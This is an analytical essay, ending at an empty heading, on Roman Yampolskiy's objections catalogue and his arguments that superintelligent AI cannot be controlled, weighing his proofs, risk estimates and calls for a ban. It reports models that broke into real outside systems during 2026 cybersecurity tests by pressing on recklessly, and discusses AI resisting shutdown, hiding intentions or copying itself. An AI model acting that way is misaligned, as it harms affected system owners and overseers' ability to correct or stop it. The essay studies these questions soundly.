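# Roman Yampolskiy on objections to AI safety and on whether advanced AI can be controlled

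## What does Yampolskiy claim, and where does he argue it?

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. He has catalogued the reasons people give for not worrying about advanced AI and replied to each. He also argues that people will never be able to control an AI much smarter than themselves, however much time and money they put into trying. He defends safety research in the catalogue, but concludes in his argument about control that such research cannot reach its main goal.

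Yampolskiy came to AI safety from computer security. In *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds with Roman Yampolskiy* (2018), a podcast episode from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, he recalled writing a dissertation on telling human players from bots in online poker rooms. He then wondered whether such defenses would still work as the bots grew more capable, which led him to consider machines at least as capable as people.

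### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. On the podcast Triggernometry (2026), Yampolskiy compared it to a "drop-in employee" that a company adds to its chat channels and gets useful work from within weeks. Superintelligence is AI that is smarter than any person across almost all fields. Narrow AI does one job, such as playing chess or predicting how proteins fold. Yampolskiy sometimes calls narrow systems superintelligent too, because they may do their job better than any human, and he uses "general superintelligence" for what he fears.

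In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) collected more than thirty definitions of the control problem and condensed them into the question of how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". A year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), he had said that control would require humanity as a whole, though not each individual, to be able to undo any change it dislikes, and that the AI must not expose people to extinction, torture or similar harm.

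Alignment means making an AI's goals or behavior fit what people want. Yampolskiy treats it as one proposal for solving the control problem, though he admits that most safety researchers would find it odd to place alignment under control. He points out that the three laws of robotics from science fiction were an older proposal, which relied on fixed rules rather than on working out what people want. Lucas Perry, who conducted the 2021 interview, objected that nobody can say what "safe" means without appealing to human values. Yampolskiy granted the point. He responds by going through every meaning of "control" he can find and asking whether it would give people what they want.

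An impossibility result is a proof that no method can do a stated thing under stated assumptions. The standard example in computing is Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. The proof doesn't rule out checking a particular program, especially one designed to be easy to check. Yampolskiy takes Turing as his model and looks for limits that would hold for any AI, whatever its design. He also borrows a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who noticed that people use "impossible" to mean either that they have a mathematical proof from specified axioms or only that "I can't see any way to do that". In the 2022 paper, Yampolskiy sets out to establish impossibility in the mathematical sense, with rigorous argument throughout and proofs where he can find them.

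Yampolskiy accepts that a simple tic-tac-toe program is safe, explainable and fully under control. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked for it would also work for easier cases, and because he expects that technical progress will eventually make people face the hardest case.

### From an open question to a claim of impossibility

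Yampolskiy did not start out with this conclusion. When Perry interviewed him for the Future of Life Institute's AI Alignment Podcast episode of 16 July 2018, he said he was still trying to understand whether the problem was solvable. A mathematical proof would settle the question, but he thought this might be the hardest problem ever given to mathematicians, since the proof would have to hold even as the system learned, changed itself and faced deliberate sabotage. Another approach was to look at track records. He said people can control a chess program, whose performance is measured by a single number, but combining two safe programs often produces an unsafe one, and millennia of law, ethics and religion have not produced reliably safe human beings.

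Two years later, he gave his answer in the preprint *On Controllability of AI*, submitted on 19 July 2020, where he offered arguments and evidence from several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. In the podcast episode of 20 March 2021, he explained the argument to a general audience and told the Future of Life Institute that he would like nothing more than for someone to prove him completely wrong. In the journal version, published on 24 May 2022, he concluded that the control problem has no solution, that "safer AI" is the best anyone can hope for, and that safer is not safe enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

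In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy sorts objections to AI safety into six groups, answers most of them in a few sentences each and suggests ways of changing skeptics' minds. In 2023, he and Vemir Ambartsoumean published a longer survey that classifies objections by the kind of mistaken thinking that, in their view, leads to them.

Two more podcast episodes followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Objections to AI Safety* (2023), from 26 May, takes in both the objections and the impossibility results, along with the question of how much risk a civilization should accept from new technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on Shoggoth, Scaling Laws, and Evidence for AI being Uncontrollable* (2024), from 2 February, is more about the systems themselves: whether anyone can explain or verify AI models, whether one AI could explain another, and whether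 AI might turn out aligned by default. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from horror fiction, and a joking name for a language model beneath its polite surface.)

Yampolskiy brings his case together in the book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), and he discussed the three parts of its title on the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You*. He argues that nobody can explain a far smarter system's decisions in a way that is both complete and simple enough for people to follow, and that nobody can predict its particular decisions. He concludes that people who neither understand what is happening nor know what comes next are not in control of the system.

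### Skeptics, deniers and safety skeptics

In the 2021 paper, Yampolskiy divides people who disagree with the safety community into "AI risk skeptics" and "AI risk deniers". A skeptic doubts that superintelligence is likely to be dangerous, that the harm would be severe, or that safety research deserves resources. A denier rejects any concern about AI, including systems already in use. He bases the distinction on the evidence. AI already in use can do harm, so he calls denying that risk "pure denialism". Superintelligence does not exist yet and can't be tested, and he concedes that the evidence of its danger is weaker, so he considers "skepticism" a reasonable word for doubts about it. He adapted this vocabulary from the climate change debate. He also counts some denial as implicit, as when a research group accepts the danger but doesn't change what it does.

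An AI safety skeptic, by contrast, accepts that AI is dangerous but doubts that anyone can make it safe, in theory or at least in practice. Yampolskiy fits that definition. He argued in the 2020 preprint that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and he states this as a finding in the journal version.

One of the objections in Yampolskiy's catalogue is "AI Can't be Safe", the view that safety research is wasted effort because parts of the control problem are impossible to solve. The works he cites as grounds for this objection include his own 2017 paper on the limits of verifying software. He replies that whether the control problem can be solved is still one of the most important open questions in the field, and that "not trying is the first step towards failure". He therefore defends safety research while sharing the objectors' doubt about what it can achieve.

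Yampolskiy gave the Future of Life Institute a reason for holding both views. Mathematicians kept working after Kurt Gödel showed that mathematics has limits, and physicists kept working after learning that nothing can exceed a maximum speed. Knowing a limit saves people from working on dead ends. It should also change what they do, he said, because an unsolvable problem calls for a different response from one that another billion dollars in grants would solve.

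In a conversation recorded on 1 September for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy no longer treated the control of advanced AI as an open question. He said it had taken him almost a decade to realize that he was not going to control "god-like super machines". He now compares the goal to a perpetual motion machine. A "perpetual safety machine" could never make a single mistake, even as it improved itself and people tried to hack it. He said his current research consists of publishing more proofs for those who remain unconvinced.

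### The 99.99% figure

Yampolskiy is widely known for his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. On Digital Disruption's *How Superintelligent AI Could Destroy Us All*, host Geoff Nielson asked him whether he really put that chance at 99.99% over the next hundred years. "Keep adding nines," he answered. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dangers of Superintelligent AI* gives much the same figure. Yampolskiy's reasoning to Nielson was that developers look set to build AGI and, soon after it, superintelligence, which nobody knows how to control. When Nielson asked why the figure was not 100%, Yampolskiy said that there might be a mistake in his arguments, and that there was a tiny chance people would be wise enough to build only narrow tools.

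Other well-known estimates are far lower. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) compared Yampolskiy's 99.99% with 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and about 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, gave no percentage but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Hinton called all such numbers wild guesses.

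In September 2026 Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that his figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that nobody should look for a meaning in each nine. He compared it to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero. On this explanation, the figure is less a forecast than a conditional claim that if someone builds general superintelligence, people will not control it and it will eventually do something to them. The hundred-year figure is different because it also has to account for the chance that nobody builds one.

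Yampolskiy expects someone to build AGI soon. In April 2026 he called 2030 a "somewhat conservative" date for it. In September he thought AI systems might begin improving themselves around 2027, though he did not claim to know how long this would take to have its full effect.

Yampolskiy declines to say how an advanced AI would kill people, because he cannot foresee the methods of something smarter than he is. On Triggernometry, he compared people to squirrels, which have no idea of guns or traps. He expects an AI to kill out of indifference more than hatred. It might cool the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, and people would die as a side effect. He does not think that losing control must mean death. When Konstantin Kisin, one of the show's hosts, suggested that an AI might keep people as well-fed pets, Yampolskiy agreed that it could happen and called it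 one of the better outcomes, but added that owners sometimes neuter their pets or put them down. He considers extinction less bad than "suffering risks", futures in which people stay alive in torment and wish they were dead.

### From a moratorium to a permanent ban

In 2021 his policy proposal was tentative. Near the end of the paper on skepticism, Yampolskiy writes that perhaps it is time to consider a temporary moratorium on AGI research, similar to the one on human cloning, while other AI research continues. The moratorium was meant to give protective technology time to get ahead of dangerous technology and improve the chances of making AGI safe. On the podcast that March he asked what would happen if people postponed the work and took five years to think. Perry answered that competition between companies and between countries was supposed to make a slowdown impossible. Yampolskiy did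 not disagree. He told the Future of Life Institute that nobody could stop the research "without completely suppressing civilization", but he denied that this was a reason to go ahead.

Yampolskiy now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence. "A pause is not enough," he told The Great Simplification. He changed his position because a pause helps only if researchers can use the extra time to solve the control problem, and he no longer believes they can. He said on Triggernometry that anyone who promises to solve it for a million dollars and a few more years is lying.

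Under his plan, developers would stop training models on all the data they can collect. They would instead pick one problem, such as detecting breast cancer, train a system only on the relevant data, and leave a person to decide when to use it. He thinks such narrow tools could deliver most of the economic and medical benefits people hope for from AI. He admits that the boundary is unclear. He told Digital Disruption that a large neural network with many abilities is hard to call narrow, and that an advanced narrow system may drift toward generality, or someone may quickly repurpose it. In 2021 he made a similar point against those who hoped to avoid the danger by building AI only as a tool. He now argues that restricting the data is still much safer than the present course, because a model trained only on chess is very unlikely to be able to do synthetic biology as well.

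When asked in September whether the world could stop at simpler tools, he replied that "not doing things is very easy". But he thinks getting everyone to stop at once requires outside pressure. The head of a single company cannot stop development, because investors would replace them, so he wants the United States and China to pressure all the leading developers together. He would appeal to both governments' self-interest, since neither the Chinese Communist Party nor an American president would stay in charge once a system more capable than all of humanity existed. In April he guessed that an agreement with China would be among the easier parts. Chinese scientists were already discussing the danger informally with American ones, and he assumed they needed their government's approval to do so.

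## Which objections to AI safety does Yampolskiy list, and are the replies good?

In his 2021 paper, Yampolskiy sorts 35 named objections to work on AI safety into six groups. He drew on earlier lists, the oldest of which was Alan Turing's 1950 replies to people who denied that machines could think.

| Group | Objections | Example | Yampolskiy's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | AI will improve slowly enough to give people time to prepare. | Nobody knows how fast it will improve, so people should prepare for the worst case. |
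| Technical | 13 | AI has no body, so it can't hurt anyone. | With internet access it could hire people, use digital currencies or have DNA made. |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do safety research until there is a superintelligence to test. | Researchers have already published a good deal of it. |
| Ethical | 4 | If smarter beings replace humanity, that is a good thing. | Most of humanity disagrees. |
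| Biased | 6 | Many leading safety researchers don't write code. | Nobody has to work in a wet lab to understand the danger of biological weapons. |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | Government regulation will prevent problems. | Laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have worked poorly. |

Yampolskiy's reply about regulation weakens his case now that he wants governments to enforce a permanent ban on general superintelligence. A handful of companies with huge data centers should be easier to police than millions of spammers, which makes his ban more feasible but suggests that he dismissed regulation too quickly in 2021.

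Five of the group names describe an objection's subject or show that it fit no other group, but "Biased" describes the supposed state of mind of the person who raises it. In the 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify the whole field of objections in that way, using nine kinds of mistaken thinking and a miscellaneous group. One kind, "negative anthropocentricism", is the belief that only humans can have some ability that a dangerous agent would need. Classifying objections this way presupposes that they are all mistaken. The survey is still the more useful of the two works, since it quotes the objectors at length and answers several points that the 2021 paper omits.

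Another list on an online forum, *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, instead sorts objections by the step in the argument that they deny. Some people think superintelligence won't arrive, or not for a very long time. Others think that it couldn't take over, that it wouldn't want to, that someone will solve the problem in time, or that a takeover would be good. This arrangement shows that partial doubts about several steps combine, which one-at-a-time replies don't account for. If disaster needs five steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is about 33%.

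Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, makes a similar point, that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of ifs. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that AI already does harm, which is true but doesn't show that the chain leading to extinction holds. Yampolskiy gives a better answer in the 2021 paper, where he argues that there are many routes to a dangerous AI and that blocking one leaves the rest open. Someone could also build a malevolent AI on purpose, and he considers that possibility the strongest argument against the skeptics. It establishes that there is a risk, but not how large it is.

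The first fifteen minutes of the Future of Life Institute's May 2023 episode cover objections. The discussion then moves to questions that can't be settled by a list of replies, such as whether robots would make the dangers easier to notice, whether AI accidents will become more common, and whether anyone will ever know who was right.

### Is superintelligence too far off, or impossible?

Some objectors think superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away and call safety research a waste of money for now. Yampolskiy replies that the safety work may take even longer, and that superintelligence may arrive sooner than they expect. A popular version of the objection compares concern about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy borrow the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that the world is already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a closer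 comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without asking what people will breathe there.

That is a good reply, but Yampolskiy goes too far when he adds that the date of human-level AI is "irrelevant", arguing that making such an AI friendly will always take longer than building it. He calls this obvious and gives no evidence. The date matters a lot when deciding how much to spend now, since work on today's systems may be useless for systems built two centuries later.

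A related objection is that nobody can see a path from current AI to AGI. Yampolskiy concedes that this may be true, but adds that language models were still improving as developers gave them more computing power. That point has held up well. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. It reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The length was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. These are largely software tasks, so the trend doesn't cover everything that AGI would have to do.

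Most forecasters underestimated AI progress, according to the writer Benjamin Todd, who scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and only company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

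Some AI researchers, including Ege Erdil, still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation and put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. The 2040 estimate is a reason to doubt Yampolskiy's dates, but it is fourteen years away, so it doesn't support the claim that the problem belongs to a later century.

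Other people think superintelligence can never exist. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* cites a 2022 poll of 97 AI researchers in which 22% said even AGI would never happen. Some of these skeptics argue that intelligence must have physical limits. Yampolskiy answers that a limit helps only if it lies no higher than human ability, which is one of the best replies in the catalogue.

He also offers a much worse reply, that even the tiniest probability of superintelligence counts against the skeptics once they multiply it by "the infinite value of the Universe". The expected loss is the probability *p* of losing something times its value *V*. When *V* is infinite, the expected loss is infinite for every *p* above zero, so a one-in-a-trillion danger weighs as much as a near certainty. Any other project with some remote chance of saving the universe gets the same infinite score, including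 a rush to build superintelligence in case it protects people from something else, so the method can't help anyone choose between them.

The reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy again multiply the probability by the stakes in 2023, but admit in footnotes that the wager is "not strong enough to be convincing". The argument doesn't need infinite stakes. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, which would justify a research field. But with finite stakes, a skeptic who puts the chance at one in a trillion can reasonably decline to help.

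The objection that AI can't come up with novel plans goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's proposed computer could not "originate anything". Yampolskiy replied with counterexamples, including an algorithm that learned to explore video games. Far stronger ones now exist. An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras recounted in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4,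 OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Lovelace's objection no longer holds for ideas, but proofs don't show whether AI can carry out a plan in the world while people try to stop it, which is a different skill.

### Do other problems matter more?

Yampolskiy gives one sentence to the objection that algorithmic bias, unemployment and opaque systems should come before a technology that doesn't exist yet, and he doesn't reply to it. This is a serious gap, because the objection is among the most common in public debate. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, call it the Distraction Argument and associate it with critics such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. They examine it because academics have given this kind of skepticism little rigorous attention.

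In their 2023 survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that near-term and long-term safety are "not an either-or issue", since some technical problems are common to both and attention to one danger raises awareness of others. The first point is sound but limited. They offer no data for the second, and the objectors believe that talk of extinction does the opposite, drawing attention away from people whom AI is harming today. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also contradict their claim that there is no choice to make when they write, a few lines later, that short-term issues may become less important over time and that work on AI risk "will dominate".

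Some critics say climate change, pandemics or injustice should come before AI safety. Yampolskiy replies that safe superintelligence is a possible "meta-solution" to all other existential threats, so funding AI safety indirectly helps with everything else. He can no longer use this argument, because if nobody can control a superintelligence, there will never be a safe one to solve the other problems. The argument was already hard to reconcile with his 2020 preprint on controllability.

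Yampolskiy also has a reason for prioritizing AI that doesn't depend on a benevolent machine. He and Ambartsoumean point out that climate change may be catastrophic without causing extinction, and that AGI may come before the worst of it. That supports making AI a high priority, but for someone with Yampolskiy's present views, it supports spending the money on a ban more than on research into control.

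### Could people switch it off, and would it be hostile?

One objection is that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Yampolskiy replies that computer viruses are a crude kind of malevolent AI, and nobody can simply switch those off. The comparison works for software that has already spread. But a virus survives because it is small and runs on millions of badly protected machines, whereas the most capable AI models need a lot of specialized hardware. The owners of that hardware can shut a model down by unplugging it, as long as the model stays there.

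The survey's fuller reply rests on an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A system that pursues almost any objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't finish the job once it is off. It might also hide its intentions, so that nobody knows when to act, or copy itself elsewhere. This explains why an AI might resist being switched off but doesn't show that it would succeed, so Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy assert what they need to prove when they call switching it off "likely an impossibility".

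Yann LeCun rejects an earlier step in the argument. He says evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and engineers have no reason to build such drives into machines. In his view, they would have to be both extremely talented and extremely careless to create the coffee-fetching robot that destroys everything in its path. Yampolskiy answers in a single sentence that research shows that such drives arise for economic and game-theoretic reasons. In the survey, he and Ambartsoumean quote the mathematician Olle Häggström, who compares the AI to a heat-seeking missile, which turns toward its target without feeling any aggression.

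Häggström's example shows that a machine doesn't need emotions to be dangerous. LeCun's doubt about whether the drives would appear is harder to answer. One critic of Omohundro in the survey asks why an AI would rewrite itself when it could build separate tools, and why it would gather resources that its goal doesn't require. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy respond that even if one account of the drives is wrong, some other mechanism could lead to the same danger. This is a poor reply because no evidence could count against it.

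On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy argued that current models already show self-preservation and deception. The incidents of 2026 support the narrower claim that a model can do harm by pressing on with an assigned task, even if nobody has given it a wish to do harm. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Breaking into systems was the assigned task, and the incidents are not evidence of a drive to survive or to gain power.

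The 2026 break-ins also bear on a more careful kind of optimism. In 2019 the AI researcher Rohin Shah, whom the survey quotes, expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and expected people to learn from the failures. He put the chance of things going well by default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how a future system will fail. The break-ins were smaller failures, and people noticed them, but they happened during testing, which many optimists rely on to catch problems safely.

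The last hope in this group is that a smarter AI would be kinder, as people seem to have become less violent over the centuries. Yampolskiy replies that the Orthogonality Thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, "directly" demonstrates otherwise. But the thesis itself needs to be demonstrated, and one of the two papers Yampolskiy cites for it, which he co-wrote, refers in its title to an AI that violates it.

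The survey gives better grounds for doubting that intelligence automatically brings kindness. That would require that objective moral truths exist, that the AI can discover them, and that knowing them makes it act on them. A very intelligent system might fail the last condition, as some very intelligent people do. This possibility is enough to reject the claim that kindness is automatic, but it doesn't show how likely a hostile or indifferent AI is. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy write that there is no evidence for either side, because no superintelligence exists.

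### Why do people doubt the danger?

Before answering the objections, Yampolskiy explains why some people doubt the risks of AI. Some have no training in the subject. Others know how to build AI but not how to make it safe, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put emergency exits. Some haven't read the literature, or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Many AI researchers and executives have careers and stock options that depend on unrestricted development, and he compares them to the tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe. He also cites ordinary biases, such as people's tendency to think that misfortune will happen to someone else, and a suggestion by the risk researcher Seth Baum that the prospect of superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth.

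The economist Robin Hanson has a less flattering explanation of why outsiders' objections stay so general. Quintin Pope (2023) reports Hanson's observation in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language, which skeptical outsiders don't usually bother to learn. The outsiders then argue about whether the belief is plausible at all rather than about its details. On this account, their ignorance of the literature is weak evidence about whether the literature is right.

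Motives can't settle the question either. Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if AI safety flourished as a field, and jokes that he has a second conflict of interest as a human being who would rather not be exterminated. His account also doesn't fit some industry leaders well. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk run companies that build AI, yet both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

The paper relies more on its comparison with climate change. Yampolskiy argues that denial delayed action on global warming and that doubts about AI risk could also delay action, with less time to recover. He likens a slow rise in AI capability to a few degrees of warming over a century, and a sudden leap to superintelligence to 100 degrees in a week. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but it is much weaker as a claim about the evidence, because climate scientists have measurements of the thing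 they are predicting. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy concede that people can make climate predictions with more confidence.

Yampolskiy defines denial as doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". But he dismisses the objection that most AI researchers are not worried as irrelevant, because "you don't get to vote on reality or truth" and 2 + 2 would not equal 5 even if every mathematician believed it. An early reader of the preprint objected that these positions are inconsistent. If consensus counts against the deniers, a consensus of unworried researchers should count too.

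Yampolskiy could draw on the paper to argue in his defense that only safety specialists are the relevant experts, just as only oncologists are the relevant experts on cancer. But people tend to go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so their agreement is weak evidence. The survey describes a similar filter, in which only people persuaded by the first arguments stay to hear the deeper ones. Yampolskiy's most promising suggestion is to give the evidence to impartial juries of scientists from other fields.

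He also says the objection misdescribes what researchers think, and here he has a better case. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. About 68% still thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers are therefore worried, but as a group they don't agree with Yampolskiy.

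### If AI cannot be made safe, why try?

In 2021, Yampolskiy replied to this objection that not trying is the first step toward failure. That made sense while he regarded the control problem as open. In 2022 he concluded in a journal that the problem has no solution, yet in their 2023 survey Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy still describe uncontrollability as something "to be resolved, not resigned to". They call giving up a poor plan and ask what better option there is. In September 2026 he told The Great Simplification that his old ambition to control such machines had been "a lot of hubris".

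Yampolskiy can no longer give the 2021 reply himself. Safety research might still make narrow systems more reliable or show governments which systems to forbid, and neither requires controlling a superintelligence. Anyone who hopes to control one has to find a fault in his arguments that control is impossible.

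## Do Yampolskiy's own proofs show that superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Much of Yampolskiy's 2022 paper collects impossibility results from other fields, such as Rice's theorem about computer programs. In his own short proofs, he tries to show that, for each of four types of control, people cannot have both safety and control "with 100% certainty" and can only trade some of one for some of the other.

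Yampolskiy ends the paper with a far stronger claim, that no design for a controlled superintelligence exists. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version published in Daily Philosophy, he writes that "no version of human control over AI is achievable". The proofs would not support these claims even if they were all sound. People ride in elevators without 100% certainty that they are safe. Yampolskiy therefore also has to show that anything less than certainty is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

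### Four types of control

Yampolskiy tells the types apart by what a self-driving car does when its passenger says "Please stop the car!"

| Type of control | How the AI treats the order | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Follows it almost literally | Stops at once, even in the middle of a highway |
| Implicit | Follows it with some common sense | Stops at the first safe place, perhaps on the shoulder |
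| Aligned | Works out what the passenger probably wants | Pulls in at the first rest stop, in case the passenger needs a restroom |
| Delegated | Doesn't wait for an order | Stops at a gym, because a workout would do the passenger good |

He also considers joining a human brain to an AI. He rejects the idea because the AI would keep improving while the brain did not, so the brain would slow the pair down and eventually stop taking part in decisions.

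A simple argument underlies the individual proofs. People sometimes give dangerous orders, through carelessness or malice. An AI that carries out such an order is not safe, but if it refuses, the person who gave the order does not control it. So no AI can both obey every order and always be safe.

That argument is valid, but it applies equally to an elevator that won't open its doors between floors, and we don't consider such an elevator out of control. The argument also uses a stricter test of control than the one Yampolskiy gave the Future of Life Institute in 2021, when he asked only that humanity as a whole be able to undo changes it dislikes. An AI that refuses to help one person make a poison could pass the 2021 test.

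### The order to disobey

An AI under explicit control does what people tell it. Yampolskiy asks what happens if someone tells it "Disobey!" To obey, it has to disobey, so it fails to follow an order whether it obeys or not, and he concludes that explicit control fails. He models the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable.

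In 2022, von Wendt and Ellen summarized the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence poses severe problems but objected that the arguments were about "grossly non-central semantics", meaning odd uses of words such as "control", and proved nothing about whether control is impossible.

The commenter is right about the order to disobey. The paradox has nothing to do with intelligence. Yampolskiy gives Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as an example of explicit control, and anyone can say "Disobey!" to Siri without Apple losing control of it. Nothing an AI could do would count as obeying that order, just as nothing would count as obeying "draw a four-sided triangle", and a designer can have it reply to either with an error message. Yampolskiy argues that the two orders differ because obeying his is what makes the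 AI disobey, but that doesn't make his order possible to follow. People who want explicit control want an AI that follows the orders it is possible to follow, above all the order to stop.

Yampolskiy gave Lucas Perry a better argument on the Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2021. He said that direct control is possible but unsafe. He compared it to a genie who grants three wishes that people come to regret, and added that some people would wish for harm. This is a good reason to want an AI that uses common sense and refuses some orders, and so to prefer implicit control to explicit control, but it doesn't show that either kind of control is impossible.

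### Handing over the decisions

Yampolskiy's case against delegated control responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up together for longer. Yampolskiy argues that present humanity (H0) would not accept a sudden switch to the values of this improved humanity (H10000000). A superintelligence acting on those values would therefore be in conflict with the people alive now. It would have to either force the values on them or turn them into people who already hold them, which would end humanity as it is today. He thinks the improved humanity would probably adopt a dangerous value, such as the view that having children is wrong, and let the species die out, but he gives no evidence that this is likely.

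The argument depends on Yampolskiy's claim that an ideal adviser would by definition have different values from ours, because an adviser with the same values would not be very useful. This is false of ordinary advisers. A doctor and a patient both want the patient to recover, and the doctor is useful because she knows which drug works. Likewise, the car that stops at the gym may be serving a wish for good health that its passenger already has.

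Yudkowsky's proposal does include changes in values, since people who became "more the people we wished we were" might want different things. But people can know more and think faster without changing what they care about most. Gaining knowledge and changing values can be hard to separate, because people who learn how a factory farm works sometimes change their values as well as their diet. Still, Yampolskiy has not shown that every useful adviser must be in conflict with the people it advises.

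Only a point about definitions survives. If the AI makes all the decisions, people don't, so delegated control isn't control. Whether it is safe is a separate question, and Yampolskiy has taken both sides. In the paper he calls delegated control "a safety nightmare", but he also writes that losing control doesn't necessarily mean an existential risk. He told the Future of Life Institute that with an ideal adviser "you may obtain safety, but you lose all control".

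Perry challenged him with the example of parents. Adults can't fully explain their decisions to a small child, but good parents act for the child's welfare, and the child can ask them for things. Yampolskiy agreed that a superintelligence could act like such a parent, but said people would then have surrendered control to it. In the paper, he likewise writes that humanity can either be looked after like babies or reject the guardian and stay free.

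His reply is fair about control, but in it he concedes that people could be safe with a system they don't understand. The example is also only partly reassuring, because evolution gave parents their attachment to their children, and nobody knows how to build a reliable equivalent into a machine. Children also grow up and take over their own decisions, which humanity might never do.

Yampolskiy then asked how one guardian could serve billions of people who disagree. In 2019 he had himself suggested giving each person a private simulated world, so that nobody would have to compromise. Perry objected that a cruel person could fill such a world with suffering. Yampolskiy suggested that the other characters need not have feelings. He admits that the plan leaves open how to control the superintelligence that runs the simulations. But if the plan works, disagreement between people does not make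 control impossible.

### The types in between

Today's AI models fall somewhere between explicit and delegated control, because developers train them to follow instructions sensibly and to refuse dangerous ones. Yampolskiy offers no separate proof for this middle range. He writes that implicit and aligned control are "just intermediates" between the extremes, and that each trades control against safety "without guaranteeing either". The critic who commented on the summary by von Wendt and Ellen called this lazy writing, because it deals with two extreme examples and dismisses everything else.

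The most serious gap in the proofs is that they cover only the extremes, and failure at both extremes doesn't imply failure in between. To rule out the middle types, Yampolskiy would have to show that safety and control can't both be high enough anywhere between the extremes. He writes that humanity is "either protected or respected, but not both", but his own example suggests otherwise. The car that pulls over onto the shoulder does what its passenger asked and keeps the passenger safe. Some orders will still force a choice between obedience and safety, but a proof about the extremes can't show how often that will happen or who can overrule the machine when it does.

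Linda Linsefors, who gave feedback on the LessWrong summary, thought it highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold the survey of impossibility results from other fields. She expected the summary to make readers less interested in Yampolskiy's work. If she is right about the paper's strengths, a reader who rejects Yampolskiy's own proofs has not yet addressed his best evidence, which is the survey.

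### Predicting a smarter mind

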